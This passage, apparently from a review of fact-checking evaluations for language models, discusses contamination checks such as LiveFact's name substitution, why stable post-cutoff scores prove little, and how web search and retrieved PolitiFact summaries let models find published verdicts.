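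LiveFact also includes a check for memorised names. Xu and colleagues replace people and places with invented ones in both the claim and the evidence, then multiply the drop in score by the share of answers that change, and by 100. If accuracy falls by 5 points and 20% of the answers change, the result is 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = 1. A model that reasons only from the evidence should get a result near 0. So far they have validated the measure only in a simulated contamination experiment.

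*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) finds that models could use older facts to settle many claims that fact-checkers covered after the models' cutoffs. Some of these claims were about historical events or long-standing policies, and others required combining several older facts. This ability is useful, but it means a score on recent claims can overstate performance on new events.

Scores that don't drop after a model's training cutoff don't prove that a test is uncontaminated either. *Test of Time* (2025) finds no drop across eight models over 26 months on questions that a language model wrote from research papers, but it does find one on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. Drops on programming and Wikipedia questions also disappeared when a language model reworded the questions. LiveFact's claims are also machine-written, so stable scores from month to month would be weak evidence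 that no model had trained on the events.

### Adding web search

Search should help with new events, and it does help with simple facts. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on facts that changed after their training. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of the open questions correctly without search, while two smaller open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, answered 95% and 92% correctly with it. These questions have definite answers on pages that can be found, but many claims in misinformation benchmarks don't.

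On those benchmarks, the effect of search is much less consistent. Across Thibault and colleagues' 24 datasets, GPT-4's F1 averages 64.6 with search and 65.0 without. Search raised F1 by 14.5 points on IFND, a dataset of Indian news, and lowered it by 18.5 points on PubHealthTab.

DeVerna and colleagues found that search raised the macro-F1 of GPT-4o by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini by 0.35, while Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without and almost never cited a page. The GPT models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 44 to 59% of their answers. For those claims, the evaluation with search mostly measured whether the model could find the published verdict.

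DeVerna and colleagues got their highest scores by building a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and giving each model the three to nine summaries closest to the claim. GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose to 0.90. They take this as evidence that leading models can map good evidence to the right label. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim being tested was among the top three 96% of the time, so a model could score well by copying the verdict. This design is sensible for recognising claims that fact-checkers have already covered, but it doesn't measure how well a model would judge a claim that nobody has checked. To measure that, researchers could remove the verdicts from the summaries, block fact-checking sites, and limit search to pages published before the first fact-check.
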